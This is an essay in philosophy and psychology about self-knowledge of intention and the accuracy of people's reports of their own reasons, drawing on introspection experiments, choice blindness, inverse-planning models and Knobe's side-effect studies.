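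The clerk in Davidson's example may not know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that he intends to make them. The example therefore threatens people's knowledge of what they are doing much more than their knowledge of what they intend. But these two kinds of knowledge are not separate if, as Thompson and others hold, intending to do something is already being embarked on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention reports one of their arguments, that this view explains why people always intend to *do* something. Even "I intend that the cistern be full" seems to mean that I intend to bring it about. Anyone who doubts that people can be in the middle of an action they have not started will still want a separate account of how they know their intentions.

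### Answering by deciding

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran offers an account of how people know their own beliefs and intentions. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I normally think about the weather and do not examine my mind. Similarly, if a friend asks whether I intend to come to dinner, I can answer by deciding whether to come. When I decide to come, I form the intention and can announce it without waiting to see what I do.

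Moran thinks a person who could learn about his attitudes only as an observer would be estranged from them, like Kate, who believes on her therapist's word that she distrusts her mother. According to O'Brien, Moran distinguishes authority in the sense of "knowing best" from authority in the sense of "being up to me". He says a person has first-person authority when we take the question of what he believes to be "settled by his decision as to what he is to believe". O'Brien complains that this does not explain how the person knows anything. It may be up to me whether I go to dinner, but it is a further claim that I know what I have settled.

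Moran's account has more difficulty with intentions that someone already has. Suppose the pumper decided last week to kill the chiefs on Friday, and an accomplice asks on Wednesday whether he still intends to. If he answers by deliberating afresh, he may form a new intention instead of reporting the old one. He would also reopen a question that, as Bratman explained, an intention is supposed to keep closed. He could instead recall what he decided, but then he relies on memory, which Moran's account does not explain.

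Setiya and Alex Byrne suggest that people find out what they intend by considering what they are doing or are going to do. Sarah Paul objects that people often say what they intend to do when they are not confident they will do it. A handout for an MIT seminar on self-knowledge gives her example, "I intend to get gas on my way home, although I might forget." This sounds natural, although Grice found a similar remark odd. Anscombe described a more extreme case, a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break under torture and is still determined not to. If he judged his intention only by what he expected to do, he would get it wrong.

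Paul's own view is that deciding gives a person his reason for ascribing the intention to himself. A conscious decision is an event he is aware of, and deciding to do something normally leaves a person intending to do it. So when the pumper decides to raise the alarm, he can conclude that he intends to raise it. He need not have a special monitor for intentions, observe his behaviour or believe that he will succeed. The view also covers the decision made last week, if the person remembers it and has no reason to think he has changed his mind.

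Paul's account depends on the man being able to tell that he has really decided. Peter Carruthers argues that intentions are never conscious, even when a person says in inner speech, "I'm going to do it". As Vierkant explains, Carruthers concludes that people know even their own intentions by observation. If he is right, the inner sentence is only evidence of a decision, and the person may misread it. Paul also says little about intentions that nobody consciously forms. A man might drift into the plot over several months, until he is pumping in order to kill without ever having decided to.

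### Whether judging can make it so

Crispin Wright suggested that an agent's judgement about what he intends might help to determine what he intends. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, sets out Wright's proposal as an equivalence that holds only in suitable conditions:

If the conditions are suitable, then a person intends to do A if and only if she judges that she intends to do A.

The conditions are that she has the concepts she needs, attends to the question, and is not deceiving herself in any way that matters. Even a realist could accept the equivalence if he thought people were very good at detecting their intentions. A good thermometer reads 20 degrees if and only if the room is at 20 degrees, because it responds to the temperature. But a meeting may be closed if and only if the chair declares it closed, because the declaration closes it. Wright thought intentions could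 be more like the meeting.

He set four tests for this claim. Anyone who understands what an intention is must be able to see by reflection alone that the equivalence is true. The conditions must say something substantial, not merely that the person has whatever she needs to be right. They must not presuppose facts about what she intends, since her judgement is supposed to determine those facts. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equivalence passes the other three tests.

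The condition about self-deception is the hardest to reconcile with these tests. If the pumper is deceiving himself about whether he intends to kill, there seems to be a fact about his intention that his judgement gets wrong. Wright answered that we may presume the condition holds unless we have reason to doubt it. This fits ordinary practice well but limits what the account can settle. If the condition fails, we cannot use the equivalence to determine what the pumper intends, and he and the onlooker are most likely to disagree when there is evidence that the condition has failed.

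Paul Boghossian raised a more general objection. The judgement "I intend to fill the cistern" is itself a mental state with a content, so something has to make it about filling the cistern rather than draining it. If only another judgement could do this, the explanation would never end. Wright's account is safer if it covers only intentions and takes the content of judgements for granted, but then some other theory has to explain that content.

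Hossein Khani believes that Davidson's later work on intention contains a view like Wright's, which would help with the difficulty that Davidson's argument for authority had with intentions. Davidson came to think that intending an action is judging unconditionally that it is desirable. A conditional judgement is not enough, because eating something may be desirable in so far as it is sweet and undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. Davidson made room for weakness of will by allowing that a man may conclude that, on balance, he has better reason not to eat it, and still judge unconditionally in favour of eating it. But judging that an action is desirable is different from judging that one intends it, and Wright's equivalence concerns judgements about one's intentions. Davidson's agent would still have to know that he had made the unconditional judgement.

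### Voicing an intention and living up to it

Expressivists think it is a mistake to ask what an avowal is based on. A child who has hurt himself cries, and later learns to say "It hurts" instead, without first examining his pain. In the same way, "I intend to leave" may voice the speaker's intention directly, which would explain why it is strange to ask him how he knows. But unlike a cry, "I intend to leave" can be true or false, and it is true if and only if someone else could truly say of the speaker that he intends to leave. The words can also appear in "If I intend to leave, I should pack", where they voice no intention.

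Dorit Bar-On answers this objection in *Speaking My Mind* (2004) by separating what a speaker does from what his sentence means. He expresses his intention by uttering the sentence, as he might by reaching for his coat. The sentence still means that he has the intention, so what he says can be true or false. Bar-On can therefore explain why hearers do not ask him for evidence, while still accepting that he has said something about himself.

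She also allows that expression can fail. A nervous patient may cry out in the dentist's chair before the drill has touched him. Similarly, a man may sincerely say "I intend to leave" when he has no such intention, and his hearers may notice nothing wrong. Her account explains why they should presume his avowal true, but it does not help them recognise the exceptions. It is also less clear how the account applies to denials. When the pumper says "I do not intend to poison them", he might be voicing an intention to keep them safe. But if he was only doing his job, he has no intention either way, and it is hard to see what state his words would voice.

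Victoria McGeer adds that people can act so as to make their self-ascriptions true. Someone who says he intends to help a friend move house on Saturday gives the friend something to rely on. If he is tempted to stay in bed, he can remind himself of what he said and get up. If he does not appear, the friend can reasonably ask for an explanation. An onlooker who predicted that he would help should revise the prediction, as the detective should correct his list, but the speaker should correct his conduct. Part of his authority comes from his power to keep his word, and he loses some of that authority if he often fails to do so.

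This explains why a person's statements about his plans can be more reliable than his self-observation would suggest. It is less helpful for explaining his statements about what he has been doing. If the pumper denies that he intends to poison the household, he can stop pumping and warn the servants, and from then on his conduct will match his denial. But he cannot now change why he was pumping for the last hour.

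## Self-interpretation and the accuracy of people's reports

The man can say why he has been pumping for the last hour only if he knows what moved him. Descartes held that people cannot be wrong about the contents of their own minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a demon able to deceive him about everything else could not deceive him about that. Gilbert Ryle took nearly the opposite view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), writing that we can find out the same sorts of things about ourselves as about other people, and by "much the same" methods.

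Ryle thought that people differ from onlookers mainly in having more evidence about their own minds. A man's conversation surprises his wife less than it did when they were engaged because she has heard more of it since, not because she has gained a private view of his mind. The man himself has heard even more, including what he says silently to himself. But more evidence does not always make him the better judge. A vain man, for example, brings every conversation round to his own successes, yet he is often the last to realise that he is vain.

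This is plausible for character traits and long-standing motives, but less so for a new intention. Suppose the pumper is sitting quietly at home and has just decided to kill the party chiefs. He has not yet done anything that he or anyone else could interpret. Ryle could say only that the man may have talked to himself about it, but Ryle did not explain how the man would learn from silent talk what he had decided.

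### A system for reading minds, turned on oneself

Peter Carruthers proposed an explanation in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argued that mind-reading, the ordinary ability to work out what other people think, want and intend, evolved to help people deal with one another, and that each of us uses the same system to learn about our own attitudes. If people had a separate system for their own minds, we would expect some illness or injury to destroy one system and spare the other. Other researchers had claimed to find such cases in autism and schizophrenia, but Carruthers reviewed the research and found none of them convincing.

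On a widely held theory of the brain, the senses send their results to many other systems at once, including those that form beliefs, make plans and read minds. Mental images and inner speech are sent out the same way, because we produce them with the same sensory systems. Carruthers held that beliefs, decisions and intentions are not sent out like this, because they have no sensory form. The pumper's mind-reading system therefore never receives his intention. It receives the feel of the handle, perhaps a mental image of the chiefs at dinner, and perhaps the silent words "They'll be dead by Friday".

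Those words might express a plan, a prediction or a hope, just as they might if he said them aloud. The system has to work out which from what he has been doing, what he remembers and what people in his position usually want. Carruthers concluded that people always learn what they intend by interpretation, but that they can know their sensory experiences, such as seeming to see red, without it.

Carruthers did not count the silent words "I'm going to do it" as a decision, because he thought a decision must settle what to do without further reasoning. In his view, the words lead to action only because the person takes them for a decision and wants to do what he has decided. This standard is demanding. If saying the words regularly ends the pumper's deliberation and starts him planning how to keep the servants away from the water, they do most of what Bratman thought an intention was for. Carruthers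 may be right that people often interpret their own inner speech, but it does not follow that no decision is ever conscious.

The argument depends most on the claim that mind-reading has only sensory input. The brain might also have a direct link from intentions to beliefs about them, like the monitor that inner-sense theorists propose. Carruthers's main reply was that people sometimes confabulate, sincerely giving a false account of their own reasons or choices. They seem to feel as sure when they confabulate as when they are right. He thought people should sometimes notice a difference if a monitor supplied the true answers and guesswork supplied the false ones.

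A defender of the monitor can say that the monitor produces its results without any feeling of where they came from. The two theories would still predict mistakes in different cases. Carruthers expects people to be wrong about themselves wherever the available evidence would also mislead an onlooker, while people with a monitor should be right in at least some of those cases.

If Carruthers is right, nobody has privileged access to his own intentions. The presumption in favour of the pumper's word could still hold, because he has more evidence than the onlooker, including his inner speech. But it would be weaker whenever that extra evidence was thin or misleading.

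### Would he be a stranger to himself?

If Carruthers is right, Moran's worry about Kate, who believes on her therapist's word that she distrusts her mother, applies to everyone. If the pumper studied his own conduct and concluded that he must intend to kill these people, he might regard this as an unfortunate fact about himself, like a bad temper, and ask a friend to lock the pump-house. People do not normally treat their intentions this way, since they expect to have to defend them.

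Carruthers replied that interpretation is usually too fast for anyone to notice. When a friend speaks, we hear what she is saying without noticing that we are interpreting sounds. He thought our inner speech also comes to us already interpreted, as a decision or a wish. He added that the mind-reading system probably works on the simplifying assumption that people know their own minds directly. This assumption works well enough in daily life, and it would explain why people find it so obvious that they have direct access, even if they do not.

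This explains why people do not feel estranged from their intentions, but it does not address Moran's further claim that a person's intentions should depend on his reasons. A better reply separates how the pumper came to have an intention from how he knows about it. Even if he always learned of his intentions by interpretation, he could still form them by weighing reasons and drop them when the reasons changed. And someone with a perfect inner monitor could know of an intention directly and still be estranged from it, because no argument of his own would change it.

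The problem with this reply is that if the pumper interprets himself, he may believe that he has settled on something when he has not. Sometimes the belief will become true, because a man who thinks he has decided to help a friend may start to act accordingly, as we would expect on McGeer's account. In other cases he will remain wrong, and neither Carruthers nor Moran can show by philosophical argument alone how often that happens.

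### The right-hand stockings

In the best-known study of such errors, reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance suggesting they thought the interviewer might be mad.

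Nisbett and Wilson had found this effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers by changing the smell of the garments. In one of their more deliberate experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, like "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mothers used Tide. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. This was not good evidence of insight, because for some words far more people claimed an influence than could have been influenced.

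People also reported influences that did not exist. Students watched a documentary while somebody ran a power saw in the hall, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their reactions by considering what would plausibly cause such a reaction. Noise seems likely to spoil a film, and a stocking's position seems unrelated to its quality. If so, people would be right whenever the real cause is also an obvious one. If a stranger hits a man, the man can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, but so can anyone who watched.

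Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. This is a good test of privileged access. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants did little better than such observers at saying what had influenced their judgements of a job applicant. Critics who reanalysed the data thought Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistics, and concluded that the participants did have some access to what had influenced them.

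The experiments are also a poor guide to how often people go wrong. Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. They also said that their own predictions about what would influence people had mostly failed, so they had been no more accurate than their participants. This makes the selection bias less serious, but cases chosen to catch errors still cannot establish how reliably people explain everyday decisions.

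*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the shoppers were asked the wrong question. The position of the stockings influenced how they decided, but someone could know how she decided without knowing what caused her to decide that way. Ben Newell and David Shanks made a similar point in 2014. A shopper might work along the table and prefer each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the last. She would usually choose a pair on the right, and she could truthfully say that she had compared quality and that position had played no part in her reasoning.

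Anscombe's distinction between reasons and causes supports this objection. "It was on the right" would not have been a shopper's reason for choosing a pair, even if it was a cause. If she said the fabric felt finer, it may have felt finer to her as she handled the last pair. She was wrong about whether position had influenced her, but nothing suggests she was wrong about what she was trying to do, which was to pick out the best stockings. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans".

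### Explaining the other hemisphere's work

Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues found more dramatic errors in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. In most of these patients, only the left hemisphere can speak. An experimenter can show something to one hemisphere alone by flashing it on the opposite side of the patient's field of view.

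Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described their results with a teenage patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed his left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel. The shovel matched the snowy scene, but P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, experimenters flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. He got up and began to leave, and when they asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke.

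These patients knew what they were doing but gave false reasons for it. Carruthers emphasized that they gave these reasons at once, with no sign of guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly makes sense of what the person does.

A defender of the inner monitor can answer that the surgeons had separated the speaking hemisphere from the information it needed. The cases show how a person may explain himself when he lacks the true explanation, but not that people with intact brains usually lack it. The evidence also comes from very few patients, and researchers disagree about how completely the operation divides a mind. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two such patients could say whether and where something had appeared on either side of their visual field, although they could not compare objects on opposite sides.

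The man who said he was going to get a Coke was wrong about why he stood up. But if he then walked to the machine and bought one, he may have acquired the intention by announcing it. An onlooker who took him at his word would have predicted the rest of his walk correctly.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The shoppers were wrong about an influence on their choices, but they knew which stockings they had chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would notice if someone swapped what they had chosen for what they had rejected. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

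Participants objected at the time to only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13 per cent. Even after counting what participants said afterwards, Johansson and colleagues found that no more than 26 per cent of the switches had been noticed. People did no better when the two faces looked quite different. They explained the choices they had not made with as much detail, feeling and confidence as the choices they had made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde might say he had picked her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding was not smiling.

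Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness. It gives stronger evidence than the stockings study that a particular person has confabulated. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that position had affected the shoppers as a group, since any one shopper might have taken the right-hand pair anyway. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they said no research programme had taken up.

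The result is less clear as evidence about intention. Participants presumably knew which face they meant when they pointed to it. A few seconds later they accepted a false record of that choice, because a man had just handed them a photograph and they had no reason to suspect a trick. They were mistaken about what they had chosen, and so also about why. Someone who has forgotten a trivial choice might still be perfectly reliable about what he now intends to do.

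A more basic doubt is that participants may have noticed switches without mentioning them. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 participants chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the wrong picture on eight of thirty trials. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Once told about the trick, they correctly identified 84 per cent of the switches, including most of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened more after switches than after normal trials, whether or not they had said anything.

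Ten of these participants had never objected. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. If so, they were not confabulating, because they did not believe what they said. They may have known what they had chosen and been playing along with the experimenter.

The same researchers then tested 23 new participants with black-and-white faces, as the earlier experiments had. The participants reported about 60 per cent of the switches at the time, but afterwards they could identify only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. The evidence that people notice a switch and stay silent is therefore much weaker for the kind of picture that made choice blindness famous. Wider pupils also show only that the brain responded to the mismatch, which might happen without the person realising it. And someone who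 learns about the trick later may pick out a switched photograph because he still dislikes it, not because he noticed the switch when it happened.

Social pressure seems to matter. In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that participants were more likely to report a switch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. If an experimenter looks careless, a participant can attribute the wrong picture to a mix-up and say so without accusing anyone of cheating. However, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* summarises earlier work in which many people missed the manipulation even when researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social effects. Some participants probably do adopt a choice they never made. The 13 per cent figure measures how often people reported the switch, and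 more may have noticed it.

To the extent that participants did accept the wrong face, their sincere statements about past choices deserve less trust than we normally give them. This weakens the presumption in their favour for small decisions that they had no reason to remember. An onlooker would not necessarily have done better, unless he had seen how the card trick was done.

### Feeling that one meant to do it

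A person might know what he intends and why, and still be wrong about whether his intention caused his action. Daniel Wegner argued that people infer this too. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), he and Wheatley argued that we feel we have willed an action when we think of it just beforehand, the thought matches what happens, and there is no other obvious cause.

In their experiment, a student and a second person, who was secretly working for the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a screen of small objects and stopped it every half-minute or so. The student heard words through headphones. On some trials, the other person followed hidden instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" shortly before or after the stop. Students then marked a scale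 from having allowed the stop to happen to having intended it.

Students gave higher ratings when they had heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they had heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. The average rating for these forced stops was near the middle of the scale, so students did not generally insist that they had made the stops themselves, though they claimed somewhat more of a role when the thought had come shortly before.

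The set-up made this mistake easy, since the student's hand was on the board and had been helping to move it throughout. Students may have felt that they and the other person stopped the cursor together, which would be a reasonable impression of a shared task. They were wrong about how much they had contributed, but it is less clear that they felt their own thoughts had caused somebody else's act.

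Later experiments did not involve a shared movement. *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, describes one in which participants were more likely to think they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if the experimenters had first led them to think ill of the victim. In another, spectators were more likely to believe they had helped a basketball player score if they had first imagined him doing well. These people were wrong about what their thoughts had caused, but the experiments did not show that they were wrong about which thoughts they had.

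Wegner drew a much broader conclusion, that the feeling of will is "not a revelation of the causal sequence by which the action was produced". He may be right that the feeling does not show us the cause directly. But a feeling based on timing and fit could still be correct nearly all the time, just as we are usually right that a ball broke a window when we saw it arrive just before the glass shattered. To show that intentions rarely cause actions, Wegner would have needed evidence about actions that people perform alone and on purpose.

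Davidson had allowed that people speak with less authority about whether a desire caused an action than about whether they have the desire. Wegner's experiments support that limit. They cast little doubt on the pumper's claim that he intends to fill the cistern, but rather more on his claim that the thought of his wages, not revenge, kept him pumping.

Surgeons have produced something like an intention by stimulating the brain. Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans*, studied seven patients who were awake during operations on brain tumours. When the surgeons applied a weak current to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move a hand or a foot, or to lick their lips. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved or spoken, although electrodes on their muscles recorded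 no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients' limbs or mouths moved, but the patients firmly denied that they had moved.

The patients with the weak current may really have had an urge to move and described it correctly, although nothing in their own plans had produced it, so it would be wrong to say that they misreported an intention. It is doubtful that an urge caused by an electrode counts as an intention, since the patients had not decided to do anything and had no reason to move. The patients who thought they had moved were wrong about what they were doing. The premotor patients were equally wrong when they denied moving, but on Anscombe's account they were not acting intentionally, so their error was not a loss of practical knowledge.

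The urges produced by the weak current are hard to explain with a simple version of self-interpretation. Patients lying on an operating table felt an urge to lick their lips, which an onlooker could not have guessed from their circumstances. Carruthers could answer that the current created a sensation or an image of moving, which the patients' mind-reading systems then interpreted. A defender of the monitor could say that the current created an urge and the monitor detected it. Descriptions from seven patients are not enough to show which explanation is right, but they do show that a person can have information about an impulse that an onlooker lacks.

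### What people know about their own choices

Wilson later withdrew part of the argument he had made with Nisbett. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he still held that people must infer the causes of responses that arise unconsciously. But he wrote that the 1977 paper had been wrong about actions caused by conscious thinking, because people have privileged access to those causes. If the pumper lies awake comparing his wages with the risk of prison and decides to take the job, he can recall that comparison, while his neighbour can only guess at it.

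Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much different considerations count in their decisions. They ran five studies and used data from 1,144 people. Participants made a hundred choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films to watch. A table listed nine features of each option, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each feature. Morris and colleagues compared these answers with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

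A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's answers rose and fell exactly in line with the weights in their choices, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no such relation. The average was 0.80 in one experiment on homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without the people who did this, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

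Participants knew less about how they had combined the features, for instance whether they had weighed several or relied on one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than the rest.

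This accuracy, unlike the shoppers', passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Morris and colleagues paid other people to study a participant's hundred choices and say what had mattered to that participant, with a bonus for getting it right. The participants had no such incentive and still did better. For homes, their answers explained about twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' answers did, and for films about five times as much.

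The observers had seen the participant's behaviour too, so most of this advantage probably came from something else. People with more experience of renting or choosing films were no more accurate, which counts against the idea that it came from memories of earlier choices or private theories such as "I could never live in a small flat". A better reply, from Carruthers, is that participants remembered and interpreted what they had said to themselves while choosing, which the observers had no access to. The experiment thus gives good evidence that people can know their own reasons better than onlookers do, but it doesn't show that they know them directly.

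It also tested people in favourable conditions, with the features laid out in a table and instructions at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers were influenced by the order in which they saw the items, which no such table would have listed. These results are compatible, since a person can know how much he cared about the size of a kitchen without knowing that he prefers whatever he sees last.

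A student thesis gives a less encouraging result for food. Farber (2026) gave 471 participants 27 choices between foods that varied in nine ways, and asked them to rank the nine features by importance. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the feature that had most influenced their choices, barely more than the 11 per cent expected if people had picked at random. However, Morris and colleagues had found from simulations that they needed about a hundred choices to measure accurately how much weight one person gave each feature. With only 27, the estimate of what most influenced a person may often have been wrong and the person's own answer right. People may also prefer to think well of their motives when choosing food.

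The same concern applies to the man at the pump. It isn't embarrassing to admit choosing a home for its kitchen, but Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate, or less willing to tell the truth, about choices in which a bias would reflect badly on them. If the man compared his wages with the danger before taking the job, we have good reason to believe his account of that comparison. But he may never have asked himself whether he would still turn up if he didn't hate the chiefs. In that case, when the onlooker asks him, he will have no earlier answer to remember and will have to work one out as she would, from what he knows of himself.

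## How far behaviour settles which intention an agent has

An observer who wants to know what the man at the pump is trying to do has to reason backwards from his actions to an aim that would make sense of them. The man has to do the same when he has no earlier answer to remember. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this reasoning a mathematical form. A planner starts with a goal and works out which acts would achieve it. On their account, an observer reverses this calculation to infer the goal from the acts.

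The model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given what it has done. It is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, multiplied by how probable the goal was before anyone saw the acts.

Suppose the onlooker at first thinks the man is equally likely to want the household dead or to want only his wages. She then sees him arrive early, work through a heavy shower and stay late. If each act has a probability of 0.8 if he wants to kill and 0.5 if he wants only the money, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. The probability that he wants to kill is now 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80. Ten such acts would raise it to 0.99.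 But if she had started with a probability of 0.1 that he wants to kill, the three acts would have raised it only to 0.31. The multiplication also assumes that each act is separate evidence. If he stayed late only because the rain had slowed him down, she has counted the same evidence twice.

In the model, figures like 0.8 and 0.5 come from an assumption about rationality. Every step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest route. The agent doesn't always choose the best action, but it chooses better actions more often, and a single number sets how much more often. When that number is 2, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to make a given move as one that would add an extra step to its route. When it is 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.6. The model is a numerical version of Dennett's intentional stance, which Baker and colleagues cite as an inspiration,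 with some allowance for error.

### How well the model matches people

In the first of three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people films of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. They told the viewers that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of these places, then paused each film partway and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall with a gap in it stood between the alien and B. If the alien went round the wall, people thought B less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path did not make people think B less likely.

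Another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien make up to four complete journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

Observers can explain an agent's detour in several ways. If a woman walking down the street suddenly turns and runs back, she may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand. Baker and colleagues built a version of the model for each explanation. They compared all three with a crude rule that the agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each version and people's judgements.

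| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, pursued with some errors | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the last step matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version in each experiment fits very closely, but which version is best varies between experiments. People seem to change their assumptions about goals to suit the task, and the model does not explain how they choose. The crude rule did almost as well as the best version in the first experiment, because most paths clearly headed for one goal. It failed mainly where the latest steps fitted two goals equally and only the earlier route favoured one.

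The correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, not whether those judgements were correct, since the dots had no goals. The participants also knew beforehand that they were watching an agent, and in the first two experiments they chose from only three goals. An onlooker at the pump has to think of the possible aims herself, and if she never thinks of the right one, the calculation will not produce it.

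### What infants expect

The expectation that agents act efficiently appears very early. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, reported that one-year-olds interpret movement this way. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from the same research group, summarises this work and reports similar evidence at nine months. Infants repeatedly watched an animated circle jump over an obstacle to reach its goal, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, and they looked longer when the circle made the familiar but now unnecessary jump than when it went straight to its goal.

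*12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* describes a later experiment in which a screen hid part of the scene. When infants saw a ball jump for no visible reason, they inferred a barrier behind the screen. This fits Dennett's view that people doubt an agent's rationality only as a last resort.

It is less clear that infants ascribe intentions. If someone asks why the chicken crossed the road, we can answer "To get to the other side" or "It wanted to be on the other side". Only the second answer mentions the chicken's mental state. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* argues that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, which involve only an action, an outcome and the obstacles in between, and later extend them to include beliefs and desires. The maze model also leaves out beliefs, since it assumes that the agent can see the whole maze.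 An observer who reasoned without ascribing beliefs could not distinguish the man who knows about the poison from one who does not.

### The chairman who did not care

Adults also let moral judgement affect what they say about intention. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent to helping it.

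Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of the others said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he had moved them out intentionally.

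On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave these characters an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad, but 1.4 for praise when it was good. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise might explain the difference in how people use "intentionally". The correlation does not establish this, since people might instead blame the chairman more because they think he acted intentionally.

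Both chairmen say that they do not care about the environment, so their decisions leave readers nothing more to infer about their attitudes. This counts against a non-moral explanation of the result, on which going ahead with a harmful plan reveals more about a man than going ahead with a harmless one, because most people would hesitate before harming the environment. Readers who gave different answers were apparently applying the word "intentionally" differently to the same state of mind.

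Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, not whether he intended to harm it. Those questions can have different answers for the pumper who says that he was only doing his job. The experiment supports those who would say that he poisoned the household intentionally, but it gives no reason to think that he was aiming at their deaths. Knobe himself did not regard ordinary usage as decisive. Still, the result gives the onlooker a reason to be careful, because she may start to describe the man's aims differently out of horror at what he did.

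### The opposite aim, pursued perversely

When the onlooker calculated a 0.80 probability that the man wanted the household dead, she assumed that he tends to choose acts that serve his aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann gave the observer as much behavioural evidence as possible. She knows the agent's policy, which specifies what it would do in every situation that could arise. To explain the policy, she needs to find a reward function and what they call a planner. The reward function lists how much the agent wants each outcome or act. The planner is a rule that turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward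 function, yields the policy.

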